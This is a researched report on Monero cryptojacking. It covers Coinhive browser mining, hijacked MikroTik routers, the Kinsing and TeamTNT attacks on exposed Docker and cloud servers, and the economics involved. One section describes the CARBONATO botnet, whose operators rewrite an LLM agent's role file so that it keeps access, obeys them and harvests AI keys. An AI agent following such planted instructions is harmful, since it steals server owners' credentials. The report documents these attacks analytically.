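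Cryptojackers can pay a pay-per-install service to put malware on computers it has already infected, so they don't have to break into any themselves. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found links to known services of this kind in only 1.7% of the Monero campaigns, but in 5 of the 53 that earned between 1,000 and 10,000 XMR and in 2 of the 15 that earned more. The true figures may be higher, because they could recognise only three such botnets, Virut, Ramnit and Nitol. They also report that other underground businesses supported about 11% of successful campaigns, but most of these seem to be campaigns that used stock mining software.

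Access to infected machines is cheap. According to TechRepublic's *Pay-per-install services provide access to thousands of compromised computers*, one service in September 2022 charged $70 for a thousand infections spread around the world (7 cents per machine) and $1,000 for a thousand in the United States ($1 per machine).

Dahan's figures give a rough idea of how soon a buyer could recover that money. If 3.3 MH/s earns $26,000 a year, a machine running at 1,700 H/s earns 3.7 cents a day. The buyer would recover 7 cents in two days and $1 in about four weeks. Throttling, idle hours or an older processor would lengthen these times, and many victims would remove the malware before the more expensive infections had paid for themselves. The service may also sell the same machine to several customers, who then compete for its processor. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil expect that after an algorithm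 change, renters would have to buy new installations to replace their outdated miners, which could add to the cost.

The trade has continued. In April 2025, ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* reported that police had used a seized customer database to trace people who had bought access to a pay-per-install botnet. Europol said the customers' purposes included cryptomining, ransomware and spying through webcams.

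### Measurements since 2019

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of malware's share of Monero mining since 2019. Later reports mostly describe single operations. An earlier part of Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy*, for example, describes an attacker who had earned an average of 300 XMR a year since June 2018. Monero now issues about 158,000 XMR a year, so at that rate this attacker would get about 0.2% of new coins.

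Researchers can still measure the share of a miner who operates openly. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) attributed individual blocks to Qubic, a project that publicly directed its participants' computers to Monero in 2025, and found that it produced an average of 23% of blocks over the measurement period. That is more than five times the share of coins that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced to malware. Cryptojackers who join ordinary pools can't be measured this way, because the blocks they help to find look the same as everyone else's. A new estimate of their share would again have to start with wallets taken from malware, and it would miss those that operators keep on their proxies.

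## Coinhive: mining in visitors' browsers

Coinhive was a service that let website owners mine Monero on their visitors' computers. A script in the page did the mining, so visitors didn't have to install anything, and closing the page stopped it. Coinhive opened in September 2017, quickly became the largest service of its kind and closed in March 2019. A popular site could mine on more than a million computers a day, but typically for only a few minutes on each.

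### How a web page mined Monero

Developers had tried mining Bitcoin in browsers as early as 2011, but specialised chips soon made it unprofitable. *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* (Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues, 2018) describes a browser miner called Tidbit, whose developers agreed in a 2015 settlement with the New Jersey attorney general's office to stop operating it. Monero made browser mining workable again because ordinary processors could run its CryptoNight algorithm reasonably well.

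To use Coinhive, a site owner added a few lines of code to a page. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when someone opened that page. The browser downloaded the miner and ran it in several background tasks so that the page still responded to clicks. There was usually one task per processor core. The miner then connected to Coinhive's pool to get work and did the hashing in WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers run much faster than ordinary scripts.

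In the same researchers' tests, a fast desktop processor reached 115 H/s with Coinhive's miner, one laptop chip 36 H/s and one phone chip 12 H/s. The miner used the whole processor by default, but site owners could throttle it. Musch and colleagues most often measured a processor load of 50–70%, but Eskandari and colleagues reported that most of the mining scripts they knew of used about 25%.

Coinhive kept 30% of the coins and paid the rest to the owner of the site key, a code in the script that identified the customer's account. It also sold other uses of the same miner, including short web links that opened only after the visitor's browser had made a set number of guesses. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth et al., 2018) found 1.7 million of these links, a third of them from a single customer. Most required no more than 1,024 guesses, or 51 seconds on the researchers' laptop.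 Hundreds of others required 10 billion billion guesses, which would have taken billions of years.

### From an alternative to advertising to theft

Coinhive presented its miner as a replacement for advertisements. Sites would earn money by using some of their visitors' processor time and electricity, so they wouldn't need to show ads or track visitors. In a poll by the news site Bleeping Computer, many readers said they would accept mining if the ads disappeared.

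But the original miner didn't ask for permission. Three days after Coinhive's launch, users of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, caught the site mining on their computers. The site's administrators described the miner as a test and asked whether users would rather have ads. They later removed the code. In October 2017 Coinhive introduced AuthedMine, a version that started only after the visitor agreed. Far fewer sites adopted it than the original. Eskandari and colleagues question how much such consent means, because visitors may not understand what they are giving up. The researchers say the same of consent to tracking.

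Criminals could use Coinhive as easily as site owners could. They needed only to get their own site key into a page that many people visited, and Eskandari and colleagues list several ways they did it:

- **Hacked sites.** In October 2017 attackers put a miner on PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, where it ran for at least four hours.
- **Shared components.** Many sites load code from other companies. In February 2018 attackers altered Browsealoud, a tool that reads pages aloud, and so placed a miner on about 4,200 sites, including those of the UK's data protection regulator and health service.
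- **Advertisements.** In January 2018 ads containing a miner reached YouTube viewers in five countries for nearly a week.
- **Browser extensions.** Archive Poster, a Chrome extension with more than 100,000 users, mined on some of their computers for days before Google removed it.

It was often hard to tell who had installed a miner. Researchers found Coinhive on the streaming site of the US broadcaster Showtime, which declined to explain how it got there. Musch and colleagues traced another miner on 315 apparently unrelated sites to a banner that their shared web host, uCoz, placed at the top of each page. This miner ran only on a visitor's first visit in any 12 hours, which made it harder to find.

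### How much Coinhive mined

Researchers can often find out how much mining malware has earned by looking up its wallet at the mining pool. They usually couldn't do this for Coinhive, because only the company knew which wallet belonged to which site key. Rüth and colleagues instead measured the whole service from the blocks it added to the Monero blockchain.

Every job from a mining pool contains a short code calculated from the transactions in the proposed block. One of those transactions pays the reward to the pool, so no other miner's block produces the same code. The researchers connected to Coinhive's servers the way a visitor's browser would and requested a new job every half second for four weeks. Whenever a job's code matched that of a block in the blockchain, they knew Coinhive had mined that block.

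Researchers found a median of 8.5 Coinhive blocks a day, or 1.18% of Monero's 720. The network's difficulty was 55.4 billion guesses per block, so at one block every two minutes, the whole network made 462 million guesses per second (MH/s). Coinhive's share was therefore about 5.5 MH/s. Its blocks earned 1,271 XMR in the four weeks, worth about $150,000 at $120 a coin. Coinhive earned similar amounts in the three full months the researchers checked, with 1,231 XMR in May 2018, 1,293 in June and 1,215 in July.

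Rüth and colleagues assumed that a browser manages 20 to 100 H/s. At those speeds, 5.5 MH/s requires between 55,000 and 275,000 visitors mining at any moment. The paper gives 58,000 to 292,000, which corresponds to the slightly higher hash rate it reports for July.

If each visit lasted three minutes, keeping 55,000 browsers mining around the clock would take 26 million visits a day. This is plausible because the 1,939 mining sites that Musch and colleagues studied had about 48 million visits a day in total.

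Coinhive's 5.5 MH/s was more than Smominru had in January 2018, but less than a third of the 19.5 MH/s that Unit 42 found across malware wallets that year. Coinhive had reported a peak of 13.5 MH/s soon after its launch. Rüth and colleagues warn against comparing that momentary peak with their four-week average, so the difference doesn't show that the service had shrunk.

### How many sites had a miner

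Estimates of the number of mining sites vary widely, mainly because researchers looked for them in different ways. Papadopoulos, Ilia and Markatos (2018), in *Truth in Web Mining*, searched the source code of about 3 million pages for names and keywords from blocklists. Rüth and colleagues opened pages in a browser and compared the WebAssembly code that the pages loaded to the code of known miners. Musch and colleagues looked for pages that kept the processor busy with one repeated function for 30 seconds without any user input.

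| Study | Pages searched | Sites found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 3 million | 107,511 | 3.6% |
| Rüth and colleagues | 1 million most popular sites | 737 | 0.07% |
| Musch and colleagues | 1 million most popular sites | 1,939 | 0.19% |

The keyword count of 107,511 sites is almost certainly too high. When Rüth and colleagues tried a blocklist called NoCoin on the million most popular sites, it flagged 993, but only 129 of them loaded mining code. Many of the rest were false alarms, including sites that used a gaming advertisement network. If the same proportion of the keyword matches were mining, the count would be about 14,000, or 0.5%.

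Musch and colleagues' count of about one site in 500 is the best estimate for popular sites because they observed the mining itself. They found another 567 sites with mining code that didn't run during the test, in some cases because the code was broken or waited for the visitor to do something. It is unclear why Rüth and colleagues found far fewer miners on a similar list of sites in the same spring. Both teams checked only front pages, so they would have missed a miner that ran only on a site's video pages, for example.

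Mining was much rarer on less popular sites. In *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (2019), Bijmans, Booij and Doerr checked 49 million domains, about a fifth of the internet, and found cryptojacking on roughly 5,400 of them (0.011%). By linking sites to one another, they also identified 204 organised campaigns, about ten times as many as earlier studies had found.

### What a visit was worth

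Eskandari and colleagues obtained the accounts of one of Coinhive's larger customers, a company that ran the miner on more than 11,000 parked domains (web addresses with no real site behind them). Over about three months, the sites had 105,580 visits averaging 24 seconds, and the company earned 0.02417 XMR, then worth $7.69. The visits add up to about 704 hours of computer time, so the company earned about 1.1 cents per hour.

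This agrees with Coinhive's estimate that a site with 10 to 20 visitors mining at any time would earn about 0.3 XMR a month, worth $101 at the time, or 0.7 to 1.4 cents per computer per hour. The figures Coinhive gave customers were therefore realistic, but few sites have 10 visitors around the clock.

For other sites, Musch and colleagues had to estimate income from visitor statistics. They assumed that each visitor mined at 80 H/s and used Coinhive's payout rate in May 2018, which gave an average of $5.80 per site per day. The most profitable site, a film site with 1.3 million daily visits, would have earned about $340 a day. At these rates, an hour of mining on a visitor's computer was worth only about 0.4 cents.

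The $5.80 average is probably too high. Across all 1,939 sites it comes to about 50 XMR a day, but the blocks that Rüth and colleagues counted in May would have left only about 28 XMR a day for all of Coinhive's customers. Some of the sites used other services, but most browser miners were Coinhive's. Part of the difference comes from throttling, which the 80 H/s assumption ignores.

### Why mining couldn't replace advertising

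Papadopoulos and colleagues compared mining with advertising for a site with 100,000 one-minute visits a month. Three ads on the page, at a typical $1 per thousand views each, would earn $300. Mining would earn about $54 if every visitor had a powerful computer running at 300 H/s, and about $9 at 50 H/s. The paper's main result, that ads earn 5.5 times as much as mining, is therefore the best case for mining, and the ratio rises to 33 with the slower computers.

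Mining earns more the longer a visitor keeps the page open. In this comparison, it earned more than the three ads after 5.3 minutes on the fastest computers and 33 minutes on the slowest. But Musch and colleagues used a later payout rate that was about 60% lower per guess. At that rate, a visitor whose computer mined at 80 H/s would have to stay for 48 minutes before mining earned more than the ads.

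Even a huge video site would probably have lost money by switching from ads to mining. Musch and colleagues calculated that Pornhub, with 81 million visits a day of about ten minutes each, could earn $50,208 a day from mining. Its ads would bring in $81,000 a day if each visitor saw only one.

The larger obstacle is that Monero issues a fixed number of coins. Pornhub's visitors would have produced about 45 MH/s, eight times Coinhive's total and a tenth of the Monero network's, enough to lower the payout per guess. All the Monero issued in a year was worth about $270 million at the $225 a coin that Musch and colleagues used. Even if websites had mined every new coin, they would have replaced only about 0.1% of the $209 billion that digital advertising earned in 2017.

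Mining also cost visitors about as much as it earned the site owner. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a desktop computer drawing an extra 35 watts while it mined. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.4 cents an hour, about the same as the site owner's income in May 2018. For a visitor on a mobile connection, the data alone cost more than half of what the site earned.

### The hijacked MikroTik routers

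In the summer of 2018, attackers found a way to run miners in people's browsers without tampering with the websites they visited. They broke into routers made by MikroTik, which sells equipment to both households and internet providers. In April, MikroTik had released an update that fixed the flaw the attackers used, but many owners hadn't installed it. The main study of the attacks is *Just the Tip of the Iceberg* (2019) by Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, and Bijmans gives a full account in the dissertation *Measuring Cybercrime* (2025).

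The mining ran in users' browsers, not on the hijacked routers. When someone behind one of these routers opened an unencrypted page, the router returned a page of its own that contained a miner and displayed the requested site inside it. The miner kept running as the user clicked from page to page within that site. A researcher quoted by SecurityWeek estimated that a single router could affect tens if not hundreds of users each day.

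Bijmans used twice-weekly scans of the internet to count the routers returning such pages. The scans found 1,452,550 different addresses between July 2018 and April 2019, with a peak of 460,618 at once on December 19. The dissertation treats each address as a router and concludes that attackers had compromised about 70% of all MikroTik routers in use. That share is probably too high, because a router whose address changed could be counted more than once. The peak is a better measure of the campaign's size.

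Half of the addresses stopped returning a miner within 18 days, but 30% still returned one after 50 days. Address changes would make infections look shorter than they were. The attackers constantly replaced the routers they lost and took routers from each other. More than half of the addresses carried at least two site keys over time. Bijmans found 140 keys in total and linked 40 of them to a single operator.

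The income is much less certain. Bijmans estimated that the ten most profitable keys earned $1.27 million a month. This estimate counts each connection through the routers to an unencrypted website as a visit of nearly five minutes, with mining at 25 hashes per second. It also uses a price of $253 a coin, to allow comparison with an earlier study. At the average price from August to December 2018, which was $92, the total would be about $460,000 a month.

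Even that estimate may be far too high, since it implies about 5,000 XMR a month for ten keys, roughly four times what Rüth and colleagues measured for the whole of Coinhive a few months earlier. A browser often opens several connections to load one page, and the method would count each as a separate visitor with its own processor. Attackers also sometimes limited where they inserted the miner. According to Trend Micro's *Over 200,000 MikroTik Routers Compromised in Cryptojacking Campaign*, after internet providers and researchers noticed the miner, one group began to insert it only into error pages.

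The estimates are more useful for comparing keys, since any error in the method should affect them all similarly. Earnings depended far more on how many people were behind each router than on how many routers were infected. The key on the most routers, 223,844 over the whole period, earned an estimated $71,000 a month. Another key earned $195,000 from only 30,135 routers, about 20 times as much per router. Six of the ten most profitable routers were in Iraq, although most infected routers were elsewhere.

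In late January 2019, about 87% of the infected routers stopped returning miners. Bijmans looked for a coordinated clean-up or a change in the scanning method that could explain the drop, but found neither. Interpol began investigating the campaigns that April.

### How visitors noticed and what browsers did

A browser miner running at full speed was easy to notice. Soon after Coinhive's launch, people reported pages that used 100% of their processor. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared three-minute visits to mining sites and to sites with ads. The typical mining site used 59 times as much processor time as a site with ads and raised the processor's temperature from 43–50°C to 73–77°C, enough to make many computers' fans speed up. Other programs ran at about half their normal speed.

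Throttling made a miner less obvious, but it could reduce the load only so far. Musch and colleagues found that even when they set Coinhive's miner to use 1% of the processor, the load never fell below 20%. About 5% of the sites in their study instead started more mining tasks than the visitor's computer had cores.

People whose traffic went through a hijacked router had more trouble finding the cause, because the miner seemed to be on every site. LevelBlue's *Mass MikroTik Router Infection* describes how a researcher investigating a surge of Coinhive activity in Brazil found a user complaining online that every page contained the miner. Removing his own router hadn't helped, probably because the hijacked one belonged to his internet provider.

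Ad blockers began blocking Coinhive within a week of its launch. Opera built the NoCoin list into its browser in January 2018, and Google removed mining extensions from the Chrome store. By mid-2018 Chrome's developers were working on limiting background pages' processor time, and Firefox's developers were considering a similar limit. Antivirus companies and some workplaces also blocked Coinhive.

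Blocklists worked against sites that loaded the miner directly from Coinhive, but many operators learned to evade them. Musch and colleagues found 940 sites that used Coinhive's pool without downloading the miner from Coinhive's servers. Some operators also disguised the code or sent its traffic through their own proxies. The best of three popular blocklists caught 56% of the 2,506 sites on which the researchers found mining code. In a test by Rüth and colleagues, the NoCoin list missed 82% of the miners on popular sites.

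Musch and colleagues proposed giving each browser tab an allowance of processor time, and slowing the tab down or warning the user once the allowance ran out. An operator could disguise a miner's name or code, but couldn't earn much without using the processor for a long time.

### Why Coinhive closed

A related study from Delft University of Technology, *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, attributes Coinhive's closure in March 2019 to the fall in Monero's price. Estimates of Coinhive's income fit this explanation. At the level of mining that Rüth and colleagues measured, its 30% share was about 375 XMR a month. That would have been worth $150,000 at Monero's peak of about $400 in early 2018, $45,000 that summer and $35,000 at the average price in late 2018. Coinhive had to pay for its servers and staff from this income.

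Customers had even less reason to continue. If Coinhive's payout per guess had stayed at its May 2018 level, an hour of a visitor's computer would have earned a customer about 0.15 cents by late 2018, well below the cost of the electricity. Rivals also offered better terms, with Omine charging 2% and CoinImp charging nothing. The router hijackers had begun with Coinhive, but by December 2018 they were dividing their routers about equally among the three services.

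Coinhive would also have had to update its miner again to stay in business after Monero changed its algorithm that March. The Delft study predicted that after the closure, fewer individual site owners would mine and criminals would look for ways to do it on a larger scale. Monero's switch to RandomX that November made mining in a web page much harder, because the new algorithm needs far more memory than the 2 MB per mining task that CryptoNight needed.

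## Kinsing: mining on exposed Linux servers and containers

Kinsing is malware that mines Monero on Linux servers, especially in the cloud. It appeared in late 2019, around the time RandomX made mining in web pages impractical, and its operators were still breaking into servers in 2026. Several security companies have described how it works, but nobody has published a reliable count of the machines it infected or the coins it earned.

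According to the Italian site iCrewPlay, the security company TrustedSec first documented the malware in January 2020. Another company, Aqua Security, named it Kinsing later that year. Antoniuk, in *Cryptomining group Kinsing expands operations to Russia, researchers warn*, says the group is also called H2Miner. In *Old Miner, New Tricks*, a report for the security company Fortinet, Pradhan (2025) uses H2Miner for the botnet and Kinsing for the remote-control program it installs.

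### How an open management interface lets strangers in

A container is a program packaged with the other files it needs and run in isolation on a shared server. This lets a company run many containers on one server or move them to another with little preparation. Docker is widely used software for running containers. Its daemon, a program that runs constantly in the background, starts and stops them on request.

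Normally the Docker daemon accepts requests only from the server it runs on. An administrator can also let it accept requests over the network, to manage the server from elsewhere. If the daemon is reachable from the internet and doesn't check who is sending requests, a stranger can send the same requests as the administrator, without exploiting a flaw in Docker. The stranger can start any container and give it access to the server's own disk and processes. The container is then no longer isolated, and the stranger controls the whole server.

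In the spring of 2020, Aqua Security's *Threat Alert* described a campaign against such servers that had gone on for months, with thousands of attempts on most days. Each attack started a container with an ordinary version of Linux, which downloaded a script of more than 600 lines. The script turned off security features, removed other miners and installed Kinsing. Kinsing then downloaded its own miner and a second script, which used login keys stored on the server to enter other machines. The second script tried only machines that it found in the server's records, and Aqua saw no scanning for new victims at this stage.

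An antivirus service labelled the miner a Bitcoin miner, but the label was probably generic. Mining Bitcoin on a server's processor would have earned almost nothing by 2020, and later reports on Kinsing describe Monero miners.

### From Docker to newly published flaws

The operators soon moved beyond Docker. By May 2024, Aqua Security had identified more than 75 applications that Kinsing exploited, according to its *Aqua Nautilus Reveals Millions of Potential Kinsing Attacks Daily* (2024). SC Media reported that most were open-source. Aqua Security's *Looney Tunables Vulnerability Exploited by Kinsing* lists targets including Redis databases, Jenkins (a tool for building and testing software) and Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers. Enterprise Security Tech reported that the security company Tenable had also found Kinsing on Tomcat web servers.

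Aqua says that Kinsing often acts faster than defenders. The dates of some well-known flaws give a rough check on this:

| Software with the flaw | Flaw made public | Kinsing attacks reported | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j, a logging component | December 2021 | 2021 | 3 weeks |
| Openfire, a chat server | May 2023 | August 2023 | 3 months |
| A core Linux library ("Looney Tunables") | October 2023 | November 2023 | 1 month |
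| ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | October 2023 | 2023 | 10 weeks |

The attacks may have started well before these limits. For Log4j and ActiveMQ, Pradhan gives only the year of the attacks, so the gaps run to the end of that year.

Kinsing was slower to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in the web-development software React that became public in December 2025. Baines's *The Return of the Kinsing* describes attacks on decoy servers run by the security company VulnCheck. The attacks came from a machine that VulnCheck first saw on March 12, 2026, about 14 weeks after the flaw became public. Other companies' decoys may have recorded Kinsing using the flaw earlier.

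The same machine also exploited the ActiveMQ flaw and another 2023 flaw, in the data-analysis tool Metabase. Old flaws can remain useful to attackers for years. The Russian security company F6 found Kinsing attacking Russian companies from April 2025 through a flaw in the testing tool PHPUnit that was patched in 2017. Antoniuk reports that most recorded attacks before then were in North America, Western Europe and Asia.

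The operators barely update their own software either. Baines and Pradhan both published checksums, which identify exact copies of a file. The main Kinsing program that Baines found in 2026 is the same file that Pradhan links to the Openfire attacks of 2023. The component that hides it is identical to one that researchers first saw in late 2020. So the operators kept a botnet going for years by adding new ways to break into servers. Other cryptojackers have done the same. In June 2026 Trend Micro described attackers who had begun installing an existing set of mining tools through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

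### Why nobody knows how large Kinsing is

In research Aqua published in 2024, its decoy servers recorded an average of eight Kinsing attacks a day, with a range of three to fifty. If that average applies to each decoy, Kinsing would first attack a newly exposed server after about three hours.

Aqua also wrote of "potentially millions of daily attacks", based on scans by Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Shodan finds exposed servers rather than attacks, so this figure is presumably the number of exposed servers multiplied by the attack rate on the decoys. At eight attacks a day each, 125,000 exposed servers would be enough for a million daily attacks. The number of infected machines can't be calculated from this figure, because most attempts may fail and many may hit the same servers repeatedly.

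Proofpoint published a sinkhole count and wallet payments for Smominru, but nobody has published either for Kinsing. Defenders usually sinkhole a botnet by taking over the domain names that infected machines look up. In Aqua's 2020 analysis, Kinsing instead contacted its control servers by their IP addresses, so defenders would need the hosting company's help or access to the servers themselves.

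The payments are also hard to trace. The miner that Aqua analysed in 2020 logged in to a server by its IP address. The server was probably a proxy that kept the operator's wallet address out of the malware.

Pradhan found three Monero wallets, one of which had appeared in H2Miner campaigns since late 2021. Neither his original report nor the copy republished as Red Sky Alliance's *VPS Used for Monero Mining* gives payment totals. The wallet in use since 2021 came from the settings of a Windows miner, so its payments might not include any earnings from the Linux servers. If its mining pool publishes statistics, the payments would still set a minimum for what the group earned.

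Even a good count of Kinsing infections would be harder to interpret than Smominru's. One cloud server can run dozens of containers, and its owner may delete and replace them several times a day, so a count of infected containers could be far higher than the number of infected servers. The servers also range from one processor core to more than a hundred, so estimating their total computing power would require details of their hardware.

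### Rival miners on the same server

Much of Kinsing's installation script is for removing rival miners. The version Aqua analysed in 2020 stopped them, deleted their files and removed their containers, along with the packages needed to start them again. The script ran again every minute. If it found certain other scheduled tasks, it deleted every scheduled task on the machine, including its own. Aqua wasn't certain why, but the likely reason is that rivals use such tasks to reinstall their miners. The 2026 version contains lists of programs to stop that Baines described as "distinctive and exhausting".

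Rivals also remove Kinsing. Remillano and Molina's *Coinminer, DDoS Bot Attack Docker Daemon Ports* describes tools for attacking Docker servers that include a script for removing other miners, Kinsing among them. In 2025, some attackers who got in through open Docker interfaces then blocked access to those interfaces, according to SecurityWeek's *Exposed Docker APIs Likely Exploited to Build Botnet*. Smominru did much the same on Windows.

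Thieves have a stronger reason to fight over computing power than over stolen data. Any number of them can copy the same password, but two miners on one processor have to share it. If both try to use the whole processor, each makes about half as many guesses as it would alone, so a thief who removes the other miner roughly doubles their income from that server. Sharing is even less attractive on small servers, because two RandomX miners together need more than 4 GiB of memory to run at full speed, and many small servers don't have that much.

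Competition also makes a new flaw valuable, because the flaw exposes servers that no rival controls yet. The first attacker to break in gets the whole processor until someone else exploits the same flaw. The attacker can block access through the flaw, keep removing rivals' miners, or accept losing the machine.

Adding up the infection counts of several botnets would therefore count some servers, and their computing power, more than once. A server may also stay hijacked for much longer than any one operator holds it, so an operator's dwell time can be short even when the owner never notices anything.

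Kinsing's long list of programs to remove shows that its developers expected competition, but nobody has measured how often it finds a rival. The best evidence that rivals do meet is still the hijacked MikroTik routers, which attackers kept taking from one another. Like those routers, open Docker interfaces are easy to find.

Kinsing's competitors use exposed servers for mining and for other purposes. In January 2024, Darktrace caught attackers starting two containers on an exposed Docker server. One mined Monero, and the other visited websites to earn credits on a traffic-exchange service. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace reveals ShadowV2 botnet exploiting Docker misconfigurations in AWS* (2025) describes a botnet that took over exposed Docker servers in Amazon's cloud and sold attacks that flood websites with traffic. Kaspersky described a miner for the cryptocurrency Dero that spread automatically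 between open Docker interfaces.

Kinsing's operators may also have looked for other income. Pradhan found their Monero miner on the same servers as password-stealing programs and Lcrypt0rx, a Windows program that demands $1,000 to unlock a victim's files. It is unclear whether the same people ran all of it. Lcrypt0rx installs miners but also overwrites the part of the disk that a computer needs to start, so the mining would end at the next restart. The newer Linux scripts also stop the victim's databases and other programs. This frees the processor for mining, but an owner whose database has stopped is likely to investigate.

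### CARBONATO, a botnet with an AI agent

In September 2026, a new botnet appeared in reports on open Docker interfaces. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes how the company's researchers found it through an online repository of Docker packages that had been open to anyone since May. In a day, they collected 4.3 GB of the operators' files, which dated back to October 2024 and covered both the botnet and a business distributing fake cryptocurrency wallet apps.

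CARBONATO gets in the same way Kinsing did in 2020. It starts a container with full access to the server, sets up a hidden connection back to the operators and looks for more open Docker interfaces on nearby networks every five minutes. Antipov (2026) explains in *Carbonato захватывает Docker-серверы через Telegram. Для взлома даже не нужны уязвимости* that ordinary scripts do all of this, without the AI.

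Once the server is under control, the scripts install Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. The operators use the program unmodified but replace the file that describes its role with 39 lines of instructions to keep access to the server, obey the operators and collect login details. The operators send a task through the messaging app Telegram. The agent passes it to a language model, which writes commands for the server and uses the results to choose what to try next. The agent then reports back in the same chat.

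Neither Antipov nor The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) describes any mining. The operators could tell the agent to install a miner, but they instruct it to prioritize the keys that customers use to access paid AI services over database passwords and other login details. The botnet also makes little direct use of the servers' processors, because the agent sends its tasks to the language model through a gateway the operators control. The hijacked server only has to run the agent and the commands it receives.

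A stolen AI key can give a thief far more computing power than the server it was stolen from has. Mining on an ordinary machine is less worthwhile because it earns only a few cents a day. No one has published a count of the servers CARBONATO has infected or the keys it has stolen, so how much it has taken is unknown.

According to 林 (2026), in *Carbonato 殭屍網路部署 AI 代理 滲透遭駭 Docker 主機*, a Docker spokesperson said the unencrypted remote interface is off by default and that the company keeps it because some customers have legitimate uses for it. Docker's documentation warns that leaving it unprotected can give strangers full control of the server. ThreatDown advises anyone whose server was affected to replace the AI keys stored on it and watch for further use of the old ones.

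## TeamTNT and the cost to cloud customers

TeamTNT is a cryptojacking group, or possibly a single person, that began attacking cloud servers in late 2019. It broke into many of the same kinds of server as Kinsing, but it also looked for login details to its victims' cloud accounts. An account can be worth far more to a cryptojacker than one server, because whoever controls it can start hundreds of new machines at the customer's expense. The customer's bill then gives a price for the stolen computing power, a figure that isn't available for hijacked home computers.

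### TeamTNT's attacks from 2019 to 2024

TeamTNT is unusually well documented because it sought attention. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, an analysis for the security company Sysdig, Lang (2022) describes a Twitter user called Hildegard, probably a German man over 25, who claimed to lead the group and joked about security companies. In November 2021, the Chilean researcher Germán Fernández posted screenshots of the group's control panel, and Hildegard replied by offering him a login to the server.

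TeamTNT first installed Monero miners on Redis servers, then moved on to exposed Docker interfaces. In a 2021 campaign called Chimaera, it also attacked Kubernetes and the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS), allegedly reaching more than 10,000 devices. That October, Trend Micro found accounts on Docker Hub, an online library of containers, that TeamTNT owned or had hijacked to distribute its miners.

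Cisco Talos thought this focus on the cloud set TeamTNT apart from most criminals. Programs on a cloud server can often get temporary login details from the provider to use storage and other services. In 2022 Lang saw TeamTNT's scripts contacting the service that issues these details. If the server's owner had given it too many permissions, the group could have used the login details to create more machines. Lang expected TeamTNT to do this if it could, but described no case in which it did.

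The group announced its retirement in 2021, though Lang's evidence shows that it was still changing its scripts the following year. Later activity is harder to attribute because other criminals had adopted its methods. Unit 42 thought one script resembling TeamTNT's was highly unlikely to be the group's own, and linked it to a rival, WatchDog. Aqua Security's *TeamTNT Reemerged with New Aggressive Cloud Campaign* attributes a 2023 campaign to TeamTNT. Datadog Security Labs (2024) found similar attacks still under way on January 30, 2024, and a list of compromised machines that the attackers had left exposed, but was uncertain who was behind the attacks.

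### Renting out stolen mining power

In October 2024 Aqua Security's *TeamTNT’s Docker Gatling Gun Campaign* reported that TeamTNT was back and was renting out its victims' computing power. The attackers used a hijacked Docker Hub account to publish about 30 container packages in a month. Around ten of these spread the malware. The rest ran miners or connected the victims' servers to marketplaces such as Mining Rig Rentals, where people rent out hash rate for cryptocurrency. The customer decides where to direct the hash rate and keeps the coins, and the thief receives a fee without having to run a mining operation.

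This arrangement would also prevent researchers from measuring a thief's income in the usual way, by looking up the wallet that received the mined coins. That wallet would belong to the renter, who might not know that the hash rate came from hijacked servers.

The report is the most direct evidence that cryptojackers sell computing power as a product, but Aqua Security writes in one place that TeamTNT was renting out the power and in another that it was preparing to. Aqua Security also doesn't give the number of machines or the earnings, so the packages show that the attackers had the means to sell hash rate, but not that anyone bought it. The product was also narrow, because someone who rents hash rate gets only mining work and can't run other programs on the servers.

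The attribution to TeamTNT is plausible but not certain. It relies on names and tools associated with TeamTNT, and on an old TeamTNT web address that had gone out of use in 2022. An imitator could have copied the names and tools, and might have been able to register the address.

The evidence of resale is better for stolen access to AI models. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes research by Google on underground services that pool stolen accounts and sell the use of large language models. One service offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google's researchers believe it could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. Its customers could use the models for any task, so they were buying something much more general than hash rate.

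### Where the $53-to-$1 ratio comes from

Sysdig's estimate that victims pay $53 for every $1 a cryptojacker earns is probably the most widely quoted figure on cloud cryptojacking. Lang found ten Monero wallets in TeamTNT's malware. They had received about 40 XMR, worth a little over $8,100 at the price in around April 2022. Lang's team then ran miners on various machines rented from AWS and found that mining one coin cost a median of about $11,000. The published totals imply 39.1 coins at $207 each:

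- cost to victims = 39.1 × $11,000 = $430,000
- income of the thief = 39.1 × $207 = $8,100
- ratio = $11,000 / $207 = 53

The ratio is the cost of mining a coin on AWS divided by the coin's value, so it doesn't depend on how many coins were mined. It would have been the same for anyone who mined Monero on those machines that spring. At the same mining cost, a Monero price of $400 would have lowered the ratio to 27, and a price of $100 would have raised it to 110.

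Lang warns that TeamTNT, which had started to hide its wallet address behind proxies, probably had other wallets. More wallets would increase both the $8,100 and the $430,000 but leave the ratio unchanged. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* links the ten wallets to the 10,000 devices of the Chimaera campaign, which would mean each device earned an average of 81 cents. A laptop of the type in the RandomX benchmarks would earn that in about three weeks at the rate implied by Dahan's 2025 figures. The known wallets could therefore account for much of the campaign's income if most infections were short or the servers were weak.

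The $430,000 is what mining the same coins on newly rented AWS machines would have cost, not a sum of actual bills. TeamTNT mostly took over servers that its victims were already running. A customer who rents a server by the hour usually pays the same whether the processor is idle or busy, so many victims may have paid nothing extra, although their own programs would have run more slowly. Customers whose cloud adds capacity automatically when demand rises may have paid more. Netskope's *Cryptojackers on the hunt for your IaaS resources* warns that without proper monitoring, a miner's load can trigger this added capacity.

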